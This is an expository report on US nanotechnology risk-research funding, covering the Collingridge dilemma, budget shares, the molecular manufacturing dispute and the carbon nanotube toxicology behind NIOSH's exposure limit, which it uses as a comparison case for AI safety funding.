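# Does funding risk research before harms appear shape a technology? The record of nanotechnology and what it predicts for AI safety

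## What nanotechnology's early risk programmes were and what counts as shaping a technology

Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). From about 2000, governments that were funding the field's development also funded research into the harm it might do, before anyone had established that it had caused any. Recipients included toxicologists, exposure scientists, lawyers, philosophers and sociologists. After more than twenty years, the record is long enough to ask whether their work changed the technology. The answer matters for AI safety research, which aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, because its funders have also spent much of their money before the harms that worry them have appeared.

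### The materials and why size matters

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with structures between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. Carbon nanotubes are hollow cylinders of carbon atoms, about one to a few tens of nanometres wide and often thousands long. Manufacturers add them to plastics and battery electrodes for strength and conductivity. Titanium dioxide, long used as a white pigment, becomes nearly transparent at the nanoscale but still blocks ultraviolet light, so sunscreen makers use it.

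Small size can change toxicity even when the chemistry stays the same. The simplest reason is that particles react with tissue at their surface, and a given mass has more surface when it is divided more finely. For solid spheres, the surface area per unit of mass is 6/(ρd), where ρ is the density and d the diameter. Sager, Kommineni and Castranova tested whether this matters in the lung by putting suspensions of titanium dioxide particles, either about 21 or about 1,000 nanometres wide, into rats' windpipes and comparing the effects 1, 7 and 42 days later. Milligram for milligram, the smaller particles were about 40 times as potent in causing inflammation and damage, but at equal surface area the difference was no longer significant. The formula gives the smaller particles about 48 times as much surface per milligram, so surface alone could account for the result, although the two powders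 also differed in crystal form. A workplace limit in milligrams per cubic metre, set for coarse dust, could therefore be too lax for the fine powder.

Nanotubes raise concern because long, thin, durable fibres resemble asbestos. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) records that by 2003 critics were already asking whether nanotechnology would be the "next asbestos".

Toxicologists had some of the relevant knowledge before any nanotechnology programme paid for it, which complicates later claims of credit. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *A look back at the NNI's interagency nanoEHS research collaboration* traces the US government's safety research partly to earlier worries about ultrafine particles, the fraction of air pollution in the same size range as nanomaterials. *Nanotoxicology* (Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster, 2005) also describes its discipline as growing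 out of ultrafine-particle studies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments had reason to suspect that nanotechnology could cause harm, but no harm had been established. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described this position in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and once those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

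Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's argument that to avoid a harm, people must know that a technology causes it and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. By 1980 everyone could see the damage, but the car had become too entangled with other technologies to change easily, which Collingridge called entrenchment. The STEPS Centre's *Governing Nanomaterials and Other Emergent Technologies* applied the same argument to nanomaterials, pointing to investments, infrastructure and consumer habits that become difficult to change well before anyone understands the effects.

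Early risk research seems to solve this problem because it tries to identify harms sooner. If toxicologists can learn what nanotubes do to lungs while only a few factories make them, people will know about the harm while it is still easy to avoid.

Collingridge would have doubted this. On Croy's reading, Collingridge thought attempts to predict a new technology's consequences were doomed, and advised making decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Croy objected that keeping decisions easy to correct also costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes might be. Croy argued that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, where people can predict some things to some degree. The toxicology of nanomaterials fits that description fairly well, since researchers could extrapolate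 from ultrafine particles. The wider social consequences of nanotechnology were harder to predict, more like those of the car in 1908.

To address those wider consequences, *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) proposed that social scientists work alongside laboratories from the start. They would study past technologies, map current research, track public attitudes and build scenarios with scientists and lay people. The method relied on small, informed adjustments rather than a single accurate forecast. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes how a centre at Arizona State University, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, adopted this method to pursue "anticipatory governance", meaning early steering through foresight, public engagement and cooperation between social and natural scientists.

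The proposal also changed the picture of who controls a technology. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, including the assumption that politicians and other outsiders do the controlling. But researchers also make early choices. If they can change direction themselves, control need not wait for a government to act.

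### Why nanotechnology became the test case

In 2000, the US government proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which has coordinated federal nanotechnology research since 2001. Its original plan included environmental, health, safety and wider societal questions. Other countries were setting up their own programmes, and officials and business leaders in Washington spoke of a race the United States might lose.

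They also had in mind the recent failure of genetically modified (GM) crops. Consumers, especially in Europe, had turned against the crops, and many in government and industry blamed this on a failure to deal with public concerns early. Fisher and Mahajan show the same reasoning applied to nuclear power, where public opposition had imposed heavy costs on the industry. *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on the governance of nanotechnology from 2003 to 2013 and found repeated references in the early ones to what Bosso calls the "GMO analogy". The comparison persisted, though some scholars thought it overdone.

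The analogy affected what the research was for. Someone who fears that nanotubes will scar workers' lungs wants to find out whether they do and, if necessary, change how factories handle them, whereas a person worried about another GM crops affair wants the public to accept the product. Research can serve that second purpose without changing the product. Both motives were present in Washington. Six days after the president signed the 2003 nanotechnology law, Philip Bond, a senior official at the Department of Commerce, urged early attention to ethical and societal issues "as a business proposition", in remarks that Fisher and Mahajan quote.

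That law was the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It obliges the federal programme to ensure attention to "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" while the technology is still in development. Among those concerns its drafters listed the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". They prescribed four means:

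- a research programme to identify societal concerns, with wide dissemination of the results;
- activities on those concerns at the nanotechnology research centres that the programme would set up;
- integration of societal research with technical research, "insofar as possible";
- regular public discussions, for example citizens' panels and consensus conferences, in which lay people question experts and give their view.

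Congress also asked for an annual account of spending on these activities and an outside review every three years of whether the programme had adequately considered the concerns. It asked too for a centre to study the implications of nanotechnology and recommend ways to prevent problems.

Fisher and Mahajan considered the integration clause radical. To their knowledge, no federally funded technology programme had joined social research to the "nuts and bolts" of technical development. They also thought the Act's duties conflicted, because the same list includes securing American leadership and speeding nanotechnology into the market. Which duty would prevail depended on how the agencies carried out the law, and there were early reasons to doubt that it would be integration. The House Science Committee had rejected an amendment reserving at least five per cent of the money for societal and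 ethical research. The Act authorised agency spending only through fiscal 2008, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes, although many of its other provisions have no end date. The Act also dealt with research and gave no agency a new power to restrict a nanomaterial, so anyone who wanted to act on a worrying result would need authority from another statute.

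### EHS research and ELSI research

The NNI divides "responsible development" into two bodies of research. One is environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, which studies what a material does to lungs or rivers, how much of it people are exposed to, and which precautions reduce the danger. Its methods are mostly toxicology, exposure measurement and risk assessment, so the rat study of titanium dioxide is a typical example.

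ELSI research covers the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology, including who gains and loses from it, who gets to decide about it, whether existing law fits it, and what the public thinks of it. Its usual tools include surveys, interviews, legal analysis and public panels. The label dates from the late 1980s and the Human Genome Project, which had its own ELSI programme.

ELSI and EHS research overlap. A lawyer who asks whether chemical law covers nanotubes, for example, is doing ELSI research about an EHS problem. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of research influence decisions in different ways. A toxicologist can identify the dose at which harm begins, and some agencies have the job of using such numbers. Usually no agency has the job of using a study of fairness or public trust. In April 2003 the political theorist Langdon Winner raised this problem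 with the House Science Committee, warning against a nano-ethics programme cut off from research and policy. Critics had often found that fault in the genome programme. Guston and Sarewitz had made much the same complaint about ELSI research a year earlier, which was why they wanted social scientists nearer the laboratory.

### What counts as shaping

Early risk research shapes a technology when it changes research directions, law or working practice, or makes them change sooner than they otherwise would have. For example, toxicologists' findings might lead a laboratory to develop a shorter or differently coated nanotube. Risk research might also lead a government to require manufacturers to report a new nanotube before selling it, or a factory to enclose the machine where dry nanotubes escape into the air.

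Journal articles, trained specialists and well-attended public forums may be valuable, but they do not count as shaping a technology unless one of the three changes follows. Making a change happen earlier does count, because a protective limit that arrives five years sooner prevents five years of exposure. The change does not have to be good, so a rule that burdens manufacturers and protects nobody still counts.

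For money to have such an effect, several things must happen in order. The money must produce findings, or at least contacts between people who would not otherwise have talked. These must reach someone with the power to act, such as a regulator, a research funder, a company's safety manager or the head of a laboratory. That person must then make a decision that leads to a lasting change. In the nanotube case, a government pays for a study, which finds lung damage at a certain dose. An agency that advises on workplace safety uses the study to recommend a limit on nanotubes in air, and factories install ventilation and keep it running.

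Research funding shapes a technology only if every step after it succeeds. If each of the four later steps had an independent 70% chance of success, only about a quarter of projects (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24) would end in a lasting change. These figures are invented, but they show why a productive research programme can have little effect.

Observers identified weak links early on. Fisher and Mahajan thought that publishing results would seldom change research by itself, because the research system was not used to outside direction, especially direction to slow down. They allowed one exception, an indisputable discovery of hazard, which would spread without any law requiring it. Bosso pointed to the link between user and decision. Nanomaterials reached the American market under decades-old laws and agency routines, and the groups with a stake in those laws could not agree on how to change them. Bosso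 concluded that fundamental reform was unlikely without a perceived crisis. An official could therefore fully accept a finding and still have little room to act on it.

Evidence about all this comes in three grades, according to how much of the chain it covers.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Nanotube example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An output exists | A funded study reports lung damage in rats | Whether anyone with power to act took notice |
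| 2 | A decision-maker used the output | An agency bases a recommended limit on the study | Whether the agency would have set the same limit anyway |
| 3 | The decision would have differed without the output | No other study could have supported a limit at that date | Whether the change lasted and did any good |

Evidence of outputs is plentiful because agencies count publications and report budgets. Evidence that research was used is harder to gather, but regulatory documents cite their sources, and scientists can explain in interviews why they changed an experiment. A citation is weaker evidence of use if the agency had already decided and wanted support for its decision.

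Grade 3 is the hardest to reach because it concerns events that did not happen. Guston and Sarewitz sketched one test. Researchers write down the future they expect for a line of laboratory work, scientists and lay people discuss it and devise alternatives, and the project then records whether one of the alternatives comes about instead. This test is flawed because the original forecast may have been wrong, in which case the work would have departed from it without any discussion. A stronger case needs a comparison, such as a similar laboratory with no social scientist in it, a country that spent little on risk research, or an older material that regulators handled without a special programme.

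## How much risk research was funded, and which risks it covered

In the 2003 Act, Congress told federal agencies to attend to nanotechnology's risks but set up no fund for this work. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) has no central budget. Each agency sets its nanotechnology spending within its ordinary budget, the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the figures, and Congress appropriates the money agency by agency. Officials then add up the nanotechnology portions and publish the total as the NNI budget, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A small coordination office, which cost $2.9 million in fiscal 2011, supports the planning, and a working group of agencies drafts joint strategies for environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, but each agency still decides what to fund.

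Agencies that already had other missions therefore put the legal duty into practice in laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2016) lists the five agencies at which the Act authorised spending: the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy, the space agency NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Of the five, only the EPA regulates chemicals.

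The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later collected details of every project that seven agencies had reported as EHS research in fiscal 2010. It published the results in *Nanotechnology* (2012). The last column shows how much of the money went to projects that the auditors judged to be mainly about risk.

| Agency | Main role | Reported as EHS research, 2010 ($m) | Clearly about risk ($m) |
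|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Funds medical research | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| NSF | Funds basic research | 27.1 | 17.1 |
| EPA | Regulates chemicals and pollution | 17.6 | 16.9 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) | Studies workplace hazards and recommends limits | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Regulates food, drugs and cosmetics | 5.3 | 3.8 |
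| NIST | Develops measurement methods | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Regulates consumer goods | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The three regulators in the table together had $23.4 million, about a quarter of the EHS money and 1.2% of federal nanotechnology spending that year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets binding limits for American workplaces, has a seat on the NNI's committee but is not among the agencies reporting research funding.

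A regulator with a small research budget can still use research that others fund, but that research may not include the routine tests it needs to make a decision. NSF and NIH mostly choose among proposals from scientists, who may have little interest in running such tests. A regulator with its own research money can commission them.

### The share that went to risk

The National Nanotechnology Initiative puts its agencies' EHS spending from fiscal 2005 to 2021 at over $1.3 billion. Its officials do not publish a total for all nanotechnology spending over the same years alongside that figure, but their other numbers yield one. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget supplement for 2023 gives a cumulative total of $40.7 billion for 2001 to 2023. Taking away the 2023 request ($1.99 billion), the 2022 estimate ($2.36 billion) and the first four years ($2.91 billion) leaves the period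 in question:

40.7 − 1.99 − 2.36 − 2.91 ≈ $33.4 billion

EHS research therefore received about 3.9% of the money (1.3 ÷ 33.4). The total appears to include about $4.6 billion of emergency pandemic spending in 2020 and 2021, mostly on COVID-19 vaccines and tests that used nanotechnology. Without that spending, the share was about 4.5%.

ELSI research received less than EHS research, but the exact amount is unknown because for years officials counted it together with education. In early 2013, the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* page listed cumulative spending since 2005 of nearly $650 million on EHS research and more than $350 million on education and societal research combined. The second figure covered school materials and technical training as well as ethics centres.

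The latest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), which the White House published in April 2026. President Trump's total request for that fiscal year was $1.45 billion. The council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024) had presented President Biden's last request, of over $2.2 billion, as the highest ever. The table compares the new figures with some earlier ones. Since the 2022 budget, officials have used a broader category, "responsible development", which includes research on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) as well as environment, health and safety (EHS).

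| Fiscal year | Category | Amount ($m) | All NNI spending ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EHS | 38 | 1,351 | 2.8% |
| 2010 | EHS | 90 | 1,913 | 4.7% |
| 2019 | EHS | 76.7 | 1,858.3 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | Responsible development | 102.8 | 2,068.1 (without pandemic vaccine and test money) | 5.0% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
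| 2026 (request) | Responsible development | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

Some of the steep fall in reported funding after 2021 may reflect changes in how agencies classified their research. NSF accounts for almost all of the net drop between 2021 and 2024, with its responsible-development figure falling from $62.2 million to $13.5 million. The FDA put all $10 million of its nanotechnology research in this category in 2021, but only $1.7 million of $12.4 million in 2024. The budget tables don't show how much of the work these agencies stopped doing and how much they relabelled.

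Requests and estimates can also differ widely from final spending. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's supplement for 2022 estimated responsible-development spending in 2021 at $67 million, about a third less than the final figure. The initiative's officials explain that much nanotechnology money comes from general research programmes, so nobody knows in advance how many relevant proposals will succeed. The figure for 2026 is a request to Congress and could be too low for the same reason.

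The decline at the agencies closest to regulation is harder to explain away. The EPA's nanotechnology research funding fell from about $18 million in 2010 to $10.6 million in 2019, according to the NNI's budget supplement for 2021. It then fell to $4.3 million in 2024, and the request for 2026 is $2.8 million. NIOSH had $10.5 million in 2024, and the 2026 request includes nothing for it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported $50,000 in 2024 and nothing since.

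### The dispute over the count

All these sums depend on what officials count as risk research, and critics disputed their count from the start. *Environmental Risks of Nanotechnology* (Dunphy Guzmán, Taylor and Banfield, 2006) examined the government's environmental nanotechnology grants for 2000 to 2004, separating research on possible harm to the environment from research on environmental uses, such as cleaning polluted water. Most of the money had gone to research on uses. Spending on research into possible harm rose markedly only in 2004, the year after the Act.

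Andrew Maynard, a physicist and then chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group, reviewed the projects individually. The government reported $37.7 million of EHS research for fiscal 2006, but Maynard's group found only about $13 million in projects that were highly relevant to risk, roughly 1% of all federal nanotechnology spending. European governments had spent about $24 million by the same criterion. Maynard told Congress in 2008 that at least 10% of the federal nanotechnology research budget should go to EHS research with defined goals.

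In a 2008 report, GAO's auditors examined the same year and reached a milder conclusion, that agencies had miscategorised 22 of 119 projects. The two counts differ because the auditors used the government's own definition, which includes any project "primarily directed" at understanding or managing risks. Maynard's group asked how much a project would help anyone identify or control the dangers of engineered nanomaterials, and a study can meet the official definition while contributing little to that. The auditors' figure is the better measure of false reporting, while Maynard's gives a better idea of how much useful knowledge the money was likely to buy, although it relied more on the assessors' judgement.

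When GAO repeated the exercise for 2010, it again found that 18% of the projects, 43 out of 236, accounting for $15.5 million, were not clearly about risk. Some were about cleaning up pollution or detecting germs, the same confusion that Dunphy Guzmán and colleagues had found years earlier. Twenty of the 43 were from NSF, whose officials said they had reported any project with some relevance to EHS. NIOSH and the FDA reported all their nanotechnology research as EHS, on the grounds that safety was their mission.

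Other errors made the published total for 2010 too low. NIH left out $8 million of EHS research paid for with economic stimulus money, and it found its projects by searching for key words, which could miss relevant work. Even without the doubtful projects, the seven agencies spent $76 million on research that was clearly about risk, or 4% of the NNI total. So by 2010 misreporting explained only a small part of the gap between actual spending and Maynard's 10%.

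In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the US national academies that advise the government on science, criticised the strategy for EHS research that the NNI had published the year before. It concluded that the document was not really a strategy, because it lacked clear goals, a plan for reaching them and a way to judge progress. It also faulted the inventory of 2006 projects on which the strategy was based, because officials had counted work that had little to do with risk and so made the gaps in knowledge look smaller than they were.

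After the 2008 audit, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) broadly agreed with GAO and promised to review how agencies reported their projects, but it had issued no new guidance by February 2012. The NNI published a new EHS strategy in 2011, which it says addressed the critiques in the 2009 review. GAO found that the strategy was clear about its purpose and the state of the science but lacked performance measures, targets, deadlines and adequate estimates of the research's cost. OSTP and the seven agencies neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's subsequent recommendations.

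The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH and the FDA, raised a more substantial objection. American drug law requires the FDA to weigh a medicine's safety against its effectiveness, so a study of a nanoscale drug may examine both, and any division of its cost between "risk" and "application" will be somewhat arbitrary. This objection is fair for medicines but much weaker for a study of nanotube dust in factory air.

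Congress never adopted the 10% minimum. The House passed a bill to renew the nanotechnology programme by 407 votes to 6 in 2008, but the Senate did not act on it, and later attempts also failed. A 10% share would have meant about $191 million in 2010, when agencies reported $90 million. Ten per cent is a round number, and neither Maynard nor the officials had an estimate of what it would cost to answer the main questions, so it is hard to say whether that would have been the right amount.

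### A law with two aims

The Act may have contributed to the low share, because it gave agencies conflicting duties to speed nanotechnology into the market and to consider societal concerns during research. The conflict that worried Fisher and Mahajan matters in practice when a study shows that a concern is serious. The proper response may then be to delay or redirect the work, which would keep the agency from fully obeying both instructions. Congress did not say which duty should take priority.

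An agency can avoid the conflict by treating safety research as a way to promote the technology. If the research reassures buyers and makes regulation predictable, it helps products reach the market. In the 2026 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council justifies responsible development partly on the ground that public confidence and regulatory certainty speed "laboratory discoveries to market". That is often true, but it gives an agency no reason to fund research whose most likely result is evidence against a promising material.

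In 2012, the National Research Council published its own research strategy for the risks of nanomaterials. Its committee was uneasy that the same initiative had to both promote nanotechnology and investigate its dangers, and recommended separate authority and accountability for EHS research.

The budgets suggest that the balance between the programme's two duties changed over time. Reported EHS spending grew about 2.4-fold between 2006 and 2010, while total NNI spending grew about 1.4-fold. Critics in Congress were pressing for more risk research during those years. The 2026 request would instead cut responsible development by 68% from the 2025 estimate, the largest proportional cut to any of the programme's five categories. It would cut the total by 32%, basic research by 27% and research facilities by 15%. The law does not rank the two duties, so an administration that cared less about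 responsible development could shrink it without breaching the other duty.

### The materials the programme studied

The EHS money mostly went to materials that companies were already making or were about to make. GAO found that the 2010 projects most often studied carbon nanotubes, nanoscale silver and nanoscale titanium dioxide. The NNI had not ranked materials for study. Its 2011 strategy offered criteria for doing so, but GAO could not tell whether agencies had the information to apply those criteria.

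That choice of subjects was sensible because workers were already handling nanotubes and toxicologists had methods for studying dust and fibres. More recently, agencies have used the same instruments to study micro- and nanoplastics, tiny fragments that nobody engineers. Much of the safety chapter in the 2026 supplement covers these plastics. The programme offered far less on the danger that had first made the public afraid of nanotechnology.

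### Molecular manufacturing and the risk left out

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described that danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), well before the government had a nanotechnology programme. He imagined molecular manufacturing by "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place one after another. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably copy itself, and its copies could do the same. Drexler supposed that each round of copying takes 1,000 seconds, so one assembler would double 36 times in ten hours and become about 69 billion (2³⁶). If such machines could sustain themselves on ordinary matter and escaped control, they might consume the living world, an outcome later called "grey goo".

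In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the scenario to a much larger audience with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy grouped self-replicating nanomachines with engineered germs and intelligent robots, and argued that people should give up the most dangerous research, "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The essay came out about three months after President Clinton announced the NNI.

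The best-known reply came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes and had urged Congress to support nanotechnology. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to manage all the atoms around the place where the new bond forms. Its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they moved would often bind to them and not come off.

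Drexler answered that the proposal involved no such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. The ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, already does something similar when it joins small molecules in a programmed order. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley accepted the comparison with biology but objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that their chemistry cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler replied that an assembler would position molecules mechanically instead of relying on water and diffusion as a cell does. Smalley then doubted that a machine could steer reactions this way without something like an enzyme.

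The dispute was over an experimental question, and neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment to answer it. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can build things to a programme, but not that they can build hard materials in a vacuum or copy themselves there. Smalley's argument about fingers was good against one design but weaker against every possible design. He closed by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

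That sentence helps explain why some people think fear shaped the programme. Drexler argued in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004) that the promise of atom-by-atom manufacture had made nanotechnology famous, and that scientists in many other fields had then adopted the word to attract money. When the same idea began to alarm people, he argued, the leaders of this coalition worried about their funding and defined nanotechnology to exclude molecular manufacturing.

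Several facts fit this explanation. Officials had a motive, because they already feared a repeat of the public revolt against genetically modified crops. An earlier House version of the 2003 Act would have ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Chemists were already doing that in the laboratory, so its feasibility was hardly in doubt. With the new wording, the programme avoided an official inquiry into molecular manufacturing, the idea that frightened people. However, the change is not evidence of the drafters' reasons for making it, and Drexler was an interested party.

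Other facts don't fit this explanation well. In the same Act, Congress asked the National Research Council to consider whether self-replicating machines and their release into nature called for standards or guidelines, which would be odd if it wanted to bury the subject. Many chemists doubted the idea for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Drexler's work was mostly design and calculation, and agencies that choose projects by peer review seldom back a large programme without laboratory results to build on. The government also funded some related work. From 2008 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, helped pay for a project on placing atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope, led by Zyvex, a company founded to pursue Drexler's idea.

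The National Research Council's 2006 review of the NNI, *A Matter of Size*, came closest to a neutral verdict. Its committee considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing, although the law's wording was narrower, and did not declare the idea either sound or impossible. The committee concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the government should support researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. This undercuts Smalley's flat rejection. It also gives a scientific reason for refusing a large programme, though not for refusing to fund small experiments.

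On balance, scientific doubt is enough to explain why molecular manufacturing got no major programme, though fear probably made its exclusion quicker and more public. The case against it included a warning about scared children, which a purely scientific disagreement would not have needed. But molecular manufacturing never had a funded research line, so fear can at most have helped keep one from starting. Even if it did, early risk research would not be responsible, because the NNI's risk budget played no part in Drexler's book or Joy's essay, which helped spread that fear.

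The exclusion did affect which risks were studied. EHS money went to research on the materials in the main programme, so a technology outside the programme had no safety research either. By 2004 Drexler had shifted his focus from the accident that made the idea notorious, in which self-copying machines spread out of control. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that deliberate misuse, such as the rapid production of new weapons, deserved more concern than such an accident. Toxicologists had no way to study the risk of misuse, and it fell outside the mission of every agency that funded them.

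## From toxicology grants to workplace exposure limits

Carbon nanotubes were among the materials that American agencies studied most, so they are a good case for following the effects of risk-research funding from the laboratory to the factory. In 2013 the workplace-safety institute NIOSH, which cannot issue binding rules, recommended a limit on carbon nanotubes in the air that workers breathe. The science behind the limit is easy to trace, but it is much harder to show that factories changed because of the recommendation.

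### What ultrafine dust and asbestos had already suggested

Before the nanotechnology programmes began, research on ultrafine particles had given toxicologists reason to suspect that nanomaterials might be harmful. By the early 1990s, epidemiologists had linked fine particles in city air to deaths from heart and lung disease. At the University of Rochester, Juraj Ferin, Günter Oberdörster and colleagues had rats inhale titanium dioxide particles about 20 or 250 nanometres in size. At similar mass concentrations, the finer dust inflamed the lungs more and the rats cleared it more slowly. A later rat study by Sager and colleagues fits that result.

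Asbestos research provided a separate warning that a material's shape could make it dangerous. Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible*, trace this idea to 1972, when Mearl Stanton proposed that durable fibres cause cancer because they are fibres, whatever their chemistry. In 1986 other researchers had rats inhale long or short asbestos fibres. The long fibres caused lung tumours and two cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane that lines the chest and abdomen, while the short fibres caused neither.

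The usual explanation is that macrophages, the scavenger cells that engulf particles in the lung and carry them away, cannot swallow fibres much longer than themselves. A macrophage that keeps trying releases chemicals that inflame the surrounding tissue, and the fibre stays where it was. Nanotubes are thin, insoluble and sometimes long, so anyone familiar with this work could see that they needed testing, but could not have predicted from it which ones were dangerous or at what dose.

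### The first animal tests

Published tests began in 2004. Chiu-Wing Lam and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center put 0.1 or 0.5 milligrams of single-walled nanotubes (tubes with one layer of carbon) into the windpipes of mice and examined the lungs 90 days later. They looked for granulomas, small knots of immune cells that form around material the body cannot remove. At the higher dose, five mice in each group developed them. At the lower dose, all five mice in a group, two of the five or none did, depending on which metal residues the nanotubes contained, according to NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (2013), the bulletin that set out the recommended limit.

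David Warheit and colleagues at the chemical company DuPont ran a similar test in rats and were less alarmed. About 15% of the rats on the high dose died within a day, but from clumps of nanotubes that blocked their airways, not from poisoning. The survivors developed granulomas, but these did not clearly increase with the dose. Warheit's group doubted that people who inhaled the material would develop them.

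In 2005 Anna Shvedova and colleagues at NIOSH used much smaller doses, 10 to 40 micrograms (millionths of a gram), which mice drew into their lungs from the back of the throat. The walls of the air sacs thickened with scar tissue (fibrosis), and the scarring continued after the early inflammation had faded. Later laboratory work suggested that this happens because well-dispersed nanotubes resemble the membrane on which lung cells grow, so the cells that make scar tissue can use them as scaffolding.

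By 2013 NIOSH had reviewed 54 animal studies, of which 44 reported inflammation, 27 granulomas and 25 fibrosis. Many of the other studies did not report on fibrosis at all, so 25 out of 54 understates how consistent the result was. In experiments that included a comparison material, nanotubes were at least as potent, milligram for milligram, as silica, asbestos or ultrafine soot.

### Do long nanotubes act like asbestos?

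The best-known test of the asbestos analogy is *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity* (Poland, Duffin and Kinloch, 2008). The researchers injected mice in the abdomen with 50 micrograms of multi-walled nanotubes, which have several layers of carbon. The abdominal lining is the same kind of tissue as the chest lining, where asbestos causes mesothelioma, and is much easier to reach. Some samples contained long, straight nanotubes and others short or tangled ones. Separate groups of mice received long asbestos, short asbestos or carbon black, a sooty powder with no fibres. The researchers examined the animals after one day and after seven.

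Long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas similar to those from long asbestos fibers, while short and tangled nanotubes caused little reaction. This was good evidence that shape mattered, because the nanotubes were all carbon and asbestos showed the same difference between long and short fibers.

However, Poland and colleagues called the work a pilot study. A week is too short for tumours to develop, and injection bypassed the lungs, so the experiment could not show whether inhaled nanotubes reach the chest lining. A later experiment by Murphy's group, described by Ahmed and colleagues, partly addressed that question. Mice drew 25 micrograms of nanotubes into their lungs, and after six weeks the long, rigid type had inflamed and scarred the outer chest lining, where human mesothelioma usually starts, while short and tangled nanotubes had not.

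Takagi and colleagues in Japan had meanwhile tested whether nanotubes cause cancer. They injected 3 milligrams of MWCNT-7, a long, rigid nanotube made by Mitsui, into mice bred to develop tumours easily, and 14 out of 16 developed mesothelioma. Critics objected that the dose was too high. In 2012 the group repeated the experiment with 3, 30 and 300 micrograms, the lowest a thousandth of the original dose, and found mesothelioma in 5, 17 and 19 out of 20 mice respectively.

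In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, placed MWCNT-7 in its Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It placed all other nanotubes in Group 3, for agents that the evidence does not allow it to classify, according to the National Law Review's *IARC Publishes Monograph on Carbon Nanotubes, Fluoro-Edenite, and Silicon Carbide*. These groups rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, and do not estimate how likely a worker is to get it. Part of the evidence came from a NIOSH experiment in which MWCNT-7 did not cause cancer by itself, but mice that inhaled it after a dose of a known carcinogen developed more tumours than mice given the carcinogen alone.

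In *Exposure of Rats to Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*, Kasai and Fukushima (2023) analysed later, longer inhalation studies of MWCNT-7, which lasted up to two years. About half the deposited fibres left the lungs within a day of exposure, but the rest stayed much longer because macrophages removed few of them from the air sacs. In the two-year study, rats that inhaled only nanotubes developed lung cancer.

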